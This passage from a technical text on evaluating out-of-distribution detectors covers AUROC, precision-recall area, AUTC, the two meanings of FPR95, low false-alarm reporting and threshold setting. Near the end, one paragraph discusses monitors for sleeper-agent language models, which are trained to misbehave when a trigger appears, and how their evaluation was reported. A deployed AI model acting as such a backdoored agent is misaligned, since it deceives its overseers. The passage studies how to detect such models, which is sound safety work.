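The half in the formula accounts for ties. Suppose the OOD input at 0.35 had scored 0.4, the same as one of the ID inputs. No threshold can separate the two, so the curve moves diagonally from (20%, 75%) to (40%, 100%). The strip under that diagonal has an average height of 0.875, which matches counting the tied pair as half a win, since the tied ID input then has 3.5 wins out of 4 counted against it. Over all 20 pairs, the AUROC is 17.5/20 = 0.875.

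A program that breaks ties by the order of the inputs in the file would give 0.85 or 0.90 instead. If a detector gave every input the same score, the program would give 100% if the OOD inputs came first and 0% if they came last, when the correct answer is 50%. Ties are a particular problem for MSP. In 32-bit arithmetic, a top probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so a very confident classifier can give many inputs identical scores.

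Scikit-learn's widely used *roc_curve* function handles ties correctly because it computes one point per distinct score. It flags inputs that score at or above the threshold, while the definition used here requires a score above it, but the only effect is on which threshold goes with each point. By default, it also leaves out points that lie on a straight line between their neighbours, which shortens the output without changing the area.

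A more common mistake is supplying scores with the wrong sign. Multiplying all the scores by −1 turns every win into a loss, so the example would give 0.15 instead of 0.85. An AUROC far below 50% is therefore a reason to check the sign convention, although it can have other causes, such as the leaked memos in Balachandran's document test.

### The best possible curve and why it depends on the outliers

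If someone knew exactly how ID and OOD inputs were distributed, there would be a best possible score. Let $p_\text{ID}(x)$ and $p_\text{OOD}(x)$ be the probability densities of the two kinds of input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 in the theory of statistical tests, implies that the detector should flag an input when the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_\text{OOD}(x)}{p_\text{ID}(x)}$$

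exceeds a threshold $\tau$. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain, this gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate.

The argument resembles packing a bag of limited capacity. Flagging a small region of inputs costs false alarms in proportion to $p_\text{ID}$ and gains detections in proportion to $p_\text{OOD}$, so the sensible order is to take the regions with the most detections per false alarm first. For a proof, let $C^*(x)$ be 1 where the likelihood-ratio rule flags an input and 0 elsewhere, and let $C(x)$ be any other rule whose false-alarm rate is no higher. Then

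$$\int \big(C^*(x) - C(x)\big)\big(p_\text{OOD}(x) - \tau\,p_\text{ID}(x)\big)\,dx \ge 0,$$

because $C^*$ is 1 wherever the second bracket is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{TPR}^* - \text{TPR} \ge \tau\,(\text{FPR}^* - \text{FPR}) \ge 0,$$

so no such rule detects more. Since the best curve is at least as high as any other at every point, it also has the largest area, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out.

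The ratio contains the OOD density, so the best score depends on the outliers. For example, suppose each input is a single number, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there are three possible kinds of outlier. The table gives the AUROC of three simple scores, in per cent, with the best possible result for each kind of outlier in bold.

| Outliers | Score $x$ (high values suspicious) | Score $\lvert x\rvert$ (values far from 0 suspicious) | Score $-\lvert x\rvert$ (values near 0 suspicious) |
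|---|---|---|---|
| mean 2, standard deviation 1 | **92.1** | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| mean 0, standard deviation 10 | 50.0 | **93.7** | 6.3 |
| mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 50.0 | 6.3 | **93.7** |

The first row is the example from Li and colleagues. Its likelihood ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so ranking inputs by $x$ is optimal. The last row is a version of an example by Zhang and Wischik in which all the outliers lie in the middle of the ID distribution, where ID values are most common. A detector that flags rare values will almost always rank these outliers as less unusual than ID inputs, even if it uses the exact ID density.

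Something similar happens with images. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images and found that it gave higher densities to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. They suggested that the house numbers have roughly the same mean as the CIFAR-10 images but vary less, like the narrow outliers in the table. Zhang and Wischik conclude that this was expected behaviour, not a malfunction of deep networks.

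Every practical detector therefore relies on an assumption about the OOD density, stated or not. *FLatS* (2023) argues that most distance-based detectors, including KNN and Mahalanobis, estimate only the ID density, which amounts to assuming that outliers are spread evenly. Zhang and Wischik find that other detectors rely on different assumptions. Scoring an image by its density, corrected for how well the file compresses, implies that outliers tend to be simple images. Scoring by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread across the classes, implies that outliers resemble ID inputs but include more that the classifier is unsure about.

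A designer can also make the assumption explicit by collecting example outliers. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which looks for unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel, uses such examples as a stand-in for the unknown distribution. It estimates the likelihood ratio without estimating either density separately. How well this works on other outliers depends on how much they resemble the examples.

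The Neyman–Pearson lemma therefore does not guarantee that one detector is best for outliers in general. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), on searches for new physics, points out that the lemma compares two fully specified distributions, and that if the alternative could be any of several, there is generally no detector that is best against all of them. In the table, for example, no score has the bold figure in more than one row.

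A high AUROC also doesn't show that the detector finds the model's mistakes, because the likelihood ratio depends on where inputs come from and not on whether the classifier gets them right. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty, using CIFAR-10 test images each labelled by about fifty people. They ranked the methods by OOD detection, and again by how well they identified inputs on which the model did worse than the best possible predictor. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the two rankings correlated at 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones. The correlations were higher, at 0.22 to 0.53, under two other measures of prediction error.

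### What AUROC is good for and what it hides

AUROC has three convenient properties, and each of them hides something that a user may need to know.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. This suits a public benchmark, whose organisers cannot know how many false alarms each future user will tolerate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, uses AUROC as its primary metric because it covers all thresholds. But most of those thresholds are useless in practice. In the worked example, 0.60 of the total area of 0.85 comes from false-alarm rates above 40%, where a food-sorting line would throw away more than 40% of the good food. Hardly anyone would accept that. Two detectors can have the same AUROC but very different detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

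AUROC also does not depend on the share of OOD inputs in the test set, because neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate does. For example, copying every ID input ten times leaves the curve unchanged. Results from test sets with different numbers of OOD inputs are therefore comparable in principle. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* notes that, for the same reason, an uninformative score gets 0.5 on any dataset. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) relies on this property in its theory of when a detector can be learned from data.

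The AUROC still depends on the mix of outliers. The AUROC of several pooled OOD sets is the average of their separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each. If a detector's AUROC is 95% on 9,000 easy outliers and 60% on 1,000 hard ones, the pooled AUROC is 91.5%, which mostly reflects the easy set. Averaging the two AUROCs with equal weight gives 77.5%.

Third, any order-preserving change to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, because pair-counting depends only on which score in each pair is higher. This lets us compare detectors whose scores are on unrelated scales, such as MSP and energy. But the AUROC doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A detector that gives all ID inputs 0.49 and all outliers 0.51 has a perfect AUROC, as does one that gives them 0 and 1.

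### The area under the precision-recall curve

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD, and recall is another name for the detection rate. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other over all thresholds. With an OOD share of $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

An operator often wants to know what fraction of the flagged inputs are outliers, since someone has to look at them. That fraction depends on how common outliers are, even at a fixed point on the ROC curve. At a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 71% of the flags are correct if one input in six is an outlier, but only 1.2% are if one in a thousand is.

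The area under this curve, often called AUPR or AUPRC, depends on the OOD share for the same reason. A common way to compute it is average precision, the mean of the precisions measured each time the threshold passes an OOD input. In the worked example the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. This is close to the AUROC only by coincidence. If each ID input appears ten times, the precisions become 1/1, 2/2, 3/13 and 4/24, and the average precision falls to 0.60, although the detector and the AUROC have not changed.

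An uninformative detector has an average precision equal to the share of test inputs that are positives (here, outliers), according to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis. An average precision of 0.60 is therefore excellent if 1% of the test inputs are outliers and poor if half of them are. The same paper gives a simulated example with few positives in which the AUROC was 0.95 but the average precision was only 0.32.

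Evaluators have handled the precision-recall area's dependence on the share of OOD inputs in different ways. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in all its experiments, which at least makes its own results comparable with each other. *OpenMIBOOD* computes the area twice, once with OOD as the positive class and once with ID, and takes the harmonic mean. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning benchmark, pairs every score from a disturbed run with a score from an undisturbed run at the same moment. This fixes the share at one half, but the benchmark still treats AUROC as the main measure and the precision-recall area as secondary.

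Many researchers believe that the precision-recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers for this claim and found that it often came with no citation, or with a citation to work that did not argue it. They also prove that the claim is wrong in general. With each threshold $t$ set at the score of a randomly chosen positive,

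$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(s > t)}\right],$$

where $P(s > t)$ is the share of all inputs that the detector flags. Both measures average the false-alarm rate over the same thresholds. The precision-recall area divides it by the share of flagged inputs, which gives much more weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

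In the worked example, an ID input scoring 0.7 ranks just above an OOD input scoring 0.6, and an ID input scoring 0.4 ranks just above an OOD input scoring 0.35. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90. Average precision rises by 0.063 if the upper pair is swapped, but by only 0.033 if the lower pair is.

The choice between the two areas should therefore depend on which errors matter most, not on how rare outliers are. McDermott and colleagues say that giving extra weight to high-scoring errors makes sense when false alarms do more harm than misses. It makes less sense when misses do more harm, because a dangerous outlier with a low score counts for little. They also show that selecting models by precision-recall area can improve results mainly for groups in which positives are common, at the expense of other groups.

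In OOD detection, the share of outliers in a test set usually reflects how many images someone happened to collect. An operator who knows the share in deployment can calculate precision at the intended threshold from the formula above. If that share is unknown, the precision-recall area of the test set doesn't help, because it depends on the test set's share, which may differ from the one in deployment by a factor of a thousand.

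### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to the third property of AUROC, its indifference to the distance between scores. Someone has to choose a threshold eventually, and a wide gap between ID and OOD scores leaves more room for a poor choice. They propose the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which plots both error rates against the threshold itself. For scores between 0 and 1,

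$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right),$$

where FNR is the miss rate. Lower is better. Zero requires every ID input to score 0 and every outlier to score 1.

The formula has a simpler form. An ID input with score $s$ is a false alarm at every threshold from 0 up to $s$, so it contributes $s$ to the first integral. An OOD input with score $s$ is a miss at every threshold from $s$ to 1, so it contributes $1-s$ to the second. Averaging over the inputs gives

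$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\bar{s}_\text{OOD} - \bar{s}_\text{ID})\big),$$

where the bars denote mean scores. AUTC is therefore just the difference between two averages in another form. The worked example has means of 0.34 for ID and 0.66 for OOD, and an AUTC of 0.34.

*AUTC*, a documentation page for pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors, gives an example in which the AUTC reflects a difference in scores that the AUROC does not. The ID scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One set of outliers scores between 2 and 3, and another between 10 and 11. The AUROC is 1.0 for both sets, but the AUTC is 0.165 for the nearer set and 0.045 for the farther one.

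A serious objection to AUTC is that transforming the scores changes it. In the worked example, an order-preserving function could move all scores of 0.3 or below close to 0 and all scores of 0.35 or above close to 1. The AUTC would fall from 0.34 to about 0.20, but the ROC curve would be identical, because each threshold on the old scores would have a matching threshold on the new ones that flagged exactly the same inputs.

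A related problem is that scores without natural limits, such as energy or Mahalanobis distance, must be rescaled before AUTC is defined. The pytorch-ood library sets the lowest score in the test set to 0 and the highest to 1 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), so a single extreme input can change the result. Rescaling the worked example this way gives an AUTC of 0.30. Raising only the top outlier's score, from 0.9 to 8.1, worsens the AUTC to 0.37, even though a detector should give outliers high scores.

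AUTC can also rank a bad detector above a perfect one. Suppose one detector scores all ID inputs at 0.45 and all outliers at 0.55. Its AUROC is 100% and its AUTC is 0.45. Another scores all ID inputs at 0.1, 70% of the outliers at 0.9 and the other 30% at 0. It cannot catch that 30% without also flagging every ID input, so its AUROC is 70%, but its AUTC is a much better 0.24.

The concern behind AUTC is still reasonable when the threshold is a fixed number on a fixed scale, because a small drift in the scores could then cause many errors. That risk depends on the size of the gap between ID and OOD scores compared with the likely drift, which AUTC does not measure. If the operator instead sets the threshold from the scores of held-out ID inputs, any order-preserving rescaling moves the threshold with the scores. The detector then flags the same inputs as before, so the change in its AUTC has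 no practical meaning.

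## Reporting detection at a fixed, low false-alarm rate

An operator who sets the threshold from ID scores is choosing a false-alarm rate, which has to be very low when outliers are rare. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are OOD. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 49,950 of the 999,000 ID inputs. If it also flags 800 of the outliers (80%), only about 1.6% of its flags are correct. With a stricter threshold that gives 0.1% false alarms and 40% detection, the detector flags 999 ID inputs and 400 outliers, so about 29% of its flags are correct.

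The stricter threshold misses 600 outliers instead of 200, which may be unacceptable. But with the looser threshold, someone has to check 63 inputs for every outlier found, instead of 3.5. Few organisations would pay for that, and people who see almost nothing but false alarms tend to stop looking carefully.

### Working out a tolerable false-alarm rate

The number of flags that people can check puts a limit on the false-alarm rate. Suppose $N$ inputs arrive in some period, a share $\pi$ of them are OOD, and the staff can check $c$ flags. The expected number of flags must not exceed $c$:

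$$N\big[(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR} + \pi\,\text{TPR}\big] \le c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{FPR} \le \frac{c/N - \pi\,\text{TPR}}{1-\pi}.$$

If a million inputs include 1,000 outliers and staff have time for 2,000 checks, it is safest to assume that the detector catches every outlier. That leaves 1,000 checks for false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.1%. An operator who doesn't know how common outliers are can still use $c/N$, here 0.2%, as a rough ceiling, because a higher rate would overload the staff even if almost every input were ID.

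An operator may care more about what share of the flags are correct. If that share must be at least $q$, the formula for precision gives

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The false-alarm rate in the example can be at most 0.04% if at least half the flags are to be correct at a detection rate of 40%. Raising the threshold to lower the false-alarm rate also lowers the detection rate, so the operator has to look for a point on the ROC curve that satisfies the inequality, and there may not be one.

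If a food-sorting line discards whatever the detector flags without anyone checking it, the false-alarm rate is the share of good food wasted, and the factory can decide directly how much waste to accept. A rate of 5% can also be reasonable if outliers are common, or if a flag only triggers a quick step, such as taking a second photograph.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC cannot show whether a detector will work at the operator's chosen false-alarm rate. For example, suppose two detectors, A and B, both have ID scores that are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A's OOD scores have a mean of 1.812 and a standard deviation of 1. B's OOD scores are higher on average but vary more, with a mean of 2.866 and a standard deviation of 2.

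If the OOD scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right), \qquad \text{TPR at false-alarm rate } \alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$ and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The first formula holds because the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$, and the AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. The second holds because a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ requires a threshold of $-\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$.

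The fraction in the first formula is 1.28 for both detectors, so both have an AUROC of 0.90. Their detection rates are very different.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection at 0.1% false alarms | 10% | 46% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 30% | 61% |
| Detection at 5% false alarms | 57% | 73% |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 43% | 66% |

At 1% false alarms, B catches twice as many outliers as A, and at 0.1% more than four times as many. B gives many outliers scores far above those of any ordinary ID input, so even a strict threshold catches them. But it also scores 7.6% of outliers below the average ID input, compared with 3.5% for A. Catching 95% of outliers with B therefore requires a threshold below the ID average, which also flags most ID inputs.

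The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of 22% and a detection rate of 85%. B is better at false-alarm rates below 22%, and A is better above that. A factory that can tolerate only 1% false alarms should buy B. A laboratory that screens for something dangerous and would rather recheck nearly half its samples than miss more than 5% of the bad ones should buy A.

### The two meanings of FPR95

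Benchmark papers usually report the AUROC alongside FPR95 (also written FPR@95 or FPR@TPR95), the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. This definition covers two different quantities, because some papers use ID as the positive class and others use OOD.

| Positive class | What FPR95 measures | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | miss rate at 5% false alarms | 43% | 27% |
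| OOD | false-alarm rate at 95% detection | 43% | 66% |

Lower is better in both rows, so B is the better detector by the first row and A is the better detector by the second. A has the same value in both rows because its ID and OOD score distributions have the same shape and spread, which makes its ROC curve symmetric. For a detector with an asymmetric curve, such as B, readers cannot convert one figure into the other without seeing the curve.

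Two papers from May 2026 define the figure in opposite ways. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID as positive, so its FPR is the chance that the detector accepts an OOD input. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on outliers in graph data, reports the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also use the first definition. So do Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023) in *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, as their definitions of true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative make clear. A survey of detectors for three-dimensional data, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), gives the second definition, and the pytorch-ood library computes it. The original *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022)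 treated ID as positive, but in version 1.5 Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, citing the machine learning convention that the anomalous class is positive.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers on outlier detection cite one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. They propose writing FPR95$_\text{ID}$ and FPR95$_\text{OOD}$ to distinguish them. A comparison table that mixes the two can easily rank the wrong method first, so anyone copying earlier results into one needs to check which definition each result uses.

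A reader can't tell from the reported values alone which definition a paper uses, because a perfect detector gets 0% and a useless one gets 95% under both. A reader can instead check which class the 95% refers to. "95% of ID inputs accepted" means the paper reports the miss rate at 5% false alarms, and "95% of outliers detected" means it reports the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. If the definition mentions only true and false positives, the paper may name the positive class where it defines other metrics. DeVries and Taylor do not name it when they define FPR at 95% TPR, but they name ID as the positive class when they define AUROC. If the text is unclear, the evaluation code should show which inputs get the label 1 and whether the sign of the score is reversed before the curve is computed.

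Some descriptions of FPR95 contradict themselves. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines it as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, then describes it as a tendency towards false alarms, although those errors are misses. *OpenMIBOOD* calls OOD the positive class but measures the FPR when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. With OOD as the positive class, the FPR is the share of ID data misclassified, so it would be 5% for every detector. The paper presumably means the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

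Renaming the metric does not always help either. Tajwar and colleagues treat ID as positive and report "FNR@95", the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. They point out that Hendrycks and colleagues called the same quantity FPR@95. Becktor and colleagues list other papers that report the true negative rate at 95% TPR, which is the detection rate at 5% false alarms when ID is the positive class.

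The simplest solution is to write out the quantity in words, as in "detection rate at 5% false alarms". *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) comes close by reporting TPR5, the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, and stating that OOD is the positive class. TPR5 and FPR95$_\text{ID}$ always add up to 100%, so old FPR95 results with ID as the positive class can be converted by subtracting them from 100%.

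Neither version of FPR95 is of much use when outliers are rare. The version with ID as positive fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, which meant about 50,000 false alarms in the opening example. The version with OOD as positive can have any false-alarm rate, and for A and B the rate is above 40%. This second version is useful when a miss is very serious, and *AnomalyClaw* (2026), which proposes an AI agent for finding anomalies in images, recommends it for medical, road-safety and infrastructure uses. But an operator needs a representative sample of outliers to set a threshold for 95% detection, and most operators don't have one, whereas setting a threshold for 1% false alarms takes only ID inputs.

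### Summarising the low end of the curve

The most direct summary is the detection rate at a few fixed false-alarm rates, such as 5%, 1% and 0.1%. These figures are easy to understand and to convert into workloads. Lower false-alarm rates require more ID test inputs. With 9,000 ID inputs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only nine false alarms, so a few unusual images can change the result a lot.

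**Partial area.** Instead of picking single points, an evaluator can compute the area under the ROC curve up to some maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$:

$$\text{pAUC}(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} \text{TPR}(f)\,df.$$

The partial area up to a 5% false-alarm rate is 0.0205 for A and 0.0327 for B. These areas are hard to interpret because their maximum is 0.05. Dividing them by $\alpha = 0.05$ gives the average detection rate over this range, which is 41% for A and 65% for B.

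There is also a standardised form, which puts chance at 0.5 and perfection at 1 to match the ordinary AUROC:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC}(\alpha) - \alpha^2/2}{\alpha - \alpha^2/2}\right).$$

Here $\alpha^2/2$ is the area of the triangle under the diagonal, which is what an uninformative detector would get. The standardised values are 0.70 for A and 0.82 for B. Scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* function returns the standardised value, not the raw partial area, when the user sets a maximum false-alarm rate. The average detection rate seems the better figure to publish, because a reader who sees 0.70 is unlikely to guess that detector A catches 41% of outliers on average over the range.

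The partial area under the ROC curve up to a 5% false-alarm rate still mostly reflects performance at rates above 1%, which make up four-fifths of the range. An operator who needs a rate of 0.1% learns little from it.

**Averaging on a logarithmic scale.** *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose scoring avoids this. The competition is about weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by matter between the galaxies and the observer. Entrants train on simulated maps of that matter, then give OOD scores to test maps. Some of the test maps come from simulations with different physics, and entrants have seen no examples of these beforehand.

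The competition score is the average detection rate at 100 false-alarm rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.05:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\text{TPR}(\text{FPR}_i).$$

Dai and colleagues chose this range because, for a scientist looking for anomalies, the false-alarm rate is the significance level of a statistical test. A level of 0.05 counts as weak evidence, and 0.001 is roughly the "three sigma" that physicists regard as stringent. The 100 rates are spaced logarithmically, so half of them are below 0.7%, compared with only about an eighth if they were evenly spaced.

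Random guessing scored 0.0128. This is about as expected, because a random score catches outliers at the same rate as it raises false alarms, so its result is the average of the 100 false-alarm rates. The best of the three baseline methods scored 0.2143. It compares a map's power spectrum, a traditional statistic that describes how matter clumps at different scales, with the simulations' predictions. An autoencoder, a neural network that tries to reconstruct its input, scored 0.1307, and a method based on a convolutional neural network scored 0.1053.

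An average detection rate of 21% leaves a lot of room for improvement, which an AUROC might have hidden. The convolutional network was half as good a detector as the power spectrum, although it had been much better at estimating cosmological parameters in the competition's first phase, where it scored 8.7 to the power spectrum's 4.6 (higher is better).

On the same measure, A would score 0.29 and B 0.59. A drawback of the measure is that it gives the most extra weight to the rates that depend on the fewest ID inputs. Someone also has to choose its two limits, and 0.001 to 0.05 would not suit an operator who needs a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

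**Logarithmic axes.** An ordinary ROC plot fits all false-alarm rates below 1% into the first hundredth of its width, where the curves of A and B look like two nearly vertical lines. On a logarithmic horizontal axis from 0.01% to 100%, each factor of ten gets a quarter of the width, and the gap between 10% and 46% detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is obvious.

A logarithmic vertical axis helps too when detection rates are very low. With both axes logarithmic, the line for random guessing stays straight, and a detector that catches 1% of outliers at 0.01% false alarms is clearly far above it. If either axis is logarithmic, the area under the plotted curve no longer equals the AUROC. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the plot has to start at a positive rate. It makes sense to start the horizontal axis no lower than the rate equal to one false alarm in the test set, since any curve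 to the left of that depends only on how the plotting software draws it.

**Detection error tradeoff plots.** A detection error tradeoff (DET) plot shows the miss rate against the false-alarm rate, so good detectors are near the bottom left corner. It stretches both axes with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which spreads out the rates near 0% and 100%. Normally distributed scores then give straight lines:

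$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{miss rate}) = -\frac{\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})}{\sigma}.$$

A's line has a slope of −1 and B's has a slope of −½, because the slope depends only on how widely the OOD scores vary compared with the ID scores. DET plots therefore help show why two detectors differ. Parallel lines mean that one detector is better at every threshold, while lines with different slopes must cross, though possibly at rates too extreme to matter. Real scores are rarely exactly normal, so real lines bend, and extending them to unmeasured false-alarm rates is risky.

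**Detection error** is the lowest average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate over all thresholds. DeVries and Taylor also report it, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*. It is the detector's lowest error rate when half the inputs are outliers. It is 18% for A and 16% for B, so it barely separates them. The thresholds that achieve it give false-alarm rates of 18% and 8%, and an operator with a thousand outliers in a million inputs would not use either threshold.

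### How often the choice of measure matters

Real detectors produce the same kinds of disagreement as A and B, though less often than one might expect. *OOD-RL-Bench* compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine types of fault, using AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection. For eight of the nine faults, the same detector did best on both measures.

The exception was a fault that exaggerated the lander's movements whenever the main engine fired. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.636, predicts the lander's next state from its current state and action. A detector based on statistics of recent readings had an AUROC of only 0.489, slightly worse than chance, yet at 95% detection it had the lower false-alarm rate, 76% against 88%. This case shows that the two measures can rank detectors differently, but both detectors raise too many false alarms for the difference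 to affect a sensible decision.

Two other results from the same benchmark are more worrying for anyone who relies on AUROC, because detectors with similar AUROCs had very different false-alarm rates. The best detector for a stuck engine had an AUROC of 0.919 and a false-alarm rate of 51% at 95% detection. The best one for a constant exaggeration of all movements had an AUROC of 0.927 and a false-alarm rate of 17% at the same detection rate.

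The second result concerns the state-predicting detector, which had the highest average AUROC of the eight. Its alarm threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out clean data, which is about as strict as a threshold can be. With that threshold, it took an average of 297 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm for the constant exaggeration, despite its AUROC of 0.927. The detector based on recent readings had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. These delays aren't directly comparable, because the recent-readings detector's threshold was a high percentile of clean scores and so allowed more false alarms. But the first detector's delay shows that a detector with a good AUROC may not give a useful alarm at a strict threshold.

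*AnomalyClaw* reports a similar pattern with images. Its method reduced the false-alarm rate at 95% detection in 11 of 12 domains, by as much as 37 points. The exception was a set of brain scans, where the AUROC improved but the false-alarm rate rose by 3 points.

These counts, eight of nine and 11 of 12, suggest that choosing a detector by AUROC usually gives the right one. But both studies used 95% detection, which is normally far from the low-false-alarm end of the ROC curve, so they cannot show how often this choice would be wrong at 1% or 0.1% false alarms.

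Dimitrić and colleagues provide some evidence that AUROC and the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate can rank detectors differently. They trained classifiers on satellite images of urban scenes and used rural scenes as the outliers. With the MSP score, a classifier trained with a falling learning rate had an AUROC of 92.0% and missed 54% of the rural scenes. Adding altered copies of the training images lowered the AUROC to 91.3%, but it also lowered the miss rate to 50%. They report only one result per training recipe, so the disagreement could be due to chance in a single training run rather than to the recipe.

 

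Dimitrić and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours in a KNN detector, using one network throughout, so this result does not depend on retraining. They tested the detector on ordinary photographs of objects such as churches and petrol pumps. Going from one neighbour to 200 lowered the AUROC from 99.0% to 97.0% but raised the miss rate at 5% false alarms from 4% to 18%. Someone tuning the detector by AUROC alone might have thought the number of neighbours hardly mattered.

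### The case for each measure

AUROC has three advantages. It uses every test input, whereas detection at 0.1% false alarms depends on the scores of a handful of ID inputs. It also leaves researchers less room to pick a flattering result, because there is only one AUROC but many possible operating points. Finally, it does not tie a public benchmark to one user's tolerance for false alarms.

*What Information Matters?* warns that AUROC can look too good when outliers are rare. Rarity doesn't change the AUROC, but it limits how much of the ROC curve an operator can use. With one outlier in a thousand inputs, the operator can use only a small part of the curve at the left edge, where false-alarm rates are lowest.

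Detectors with the same AUROC can differ even more than A and B do at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose one detector scores a fifth of the outliers above every ID input and guesses at random on the rest. Another detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for ID inputs and outliers, but the mean for outliers is 0.358 standard deviations higher. Both have an AUROC of 60%, which most researchers would dismiss. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first catches 20% of the outliers and the second catches 0.3%.

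Researchers who study privacy attacks on machine-learning models had the same problem. An attack that reveals a secret about one person in a thousand with near certainty is a serious threat, even if its average performance is barely above chance. Many of these researchers now report detection at false-alarm rates such as 0.1% and 0.001%, and plot ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes.

The same argument applies to classifiers that look for deceptive behaviour in language models, where nearly all inputs are harmless. Anthropic published such classifiers for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Their AUROCs were about 97% to 99%, a range in which AUROC hardly distinguishes one classifier from another. The plots enlarged the region below 5% false alarms, so readers could estimate the detection rate at 1% false alarms but not at 0.1%. A later researcher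 with a better classifier therefore could not have shown an improvement at 0.1%.

On balance, detection at a low false-alarm rate should be the main result whenever the detector has an intended use, with AUROC beside it as a check on the rest of the curve. Fixing the false-alarm rates before running the test, and reporting the results at all of them, prevents researchers from choosing a rate that flatters their detector. For a benchmark with no particular user, AUROC can remain the main result if the same table includes detection rates at false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1%. Publishing the score of every test input takes almost no effort and would let readers compute the detection rate at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate.

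## Setting the threshold and allowing for a finite sample

After choosing a false-alarm rate, an operator still needs to set the threshold, which is the score above which the detector raises a flag. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a new detector, also notes, in-distribution inputs alone are enough to set it, even if the detector is bad. A bad detector will miss more out-of-distribution inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

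### From a target rate to a threshold

The procedure has five steps.

1. Score a calibration set of $n$ ID inputs that played no part in training or tuning.
2. Multiply the target false-alarm rate $\alpha$ by $n+1$ and round down to a whole number $\ell$.
3. Take the $\ell$-th highest calibration score as the threshold.
4. Freeze the threshold, and flag any later input that scores strictly above it.
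5. Run the frozen detector on separate ID and OOD test inputs, and count the false alarms and detections.

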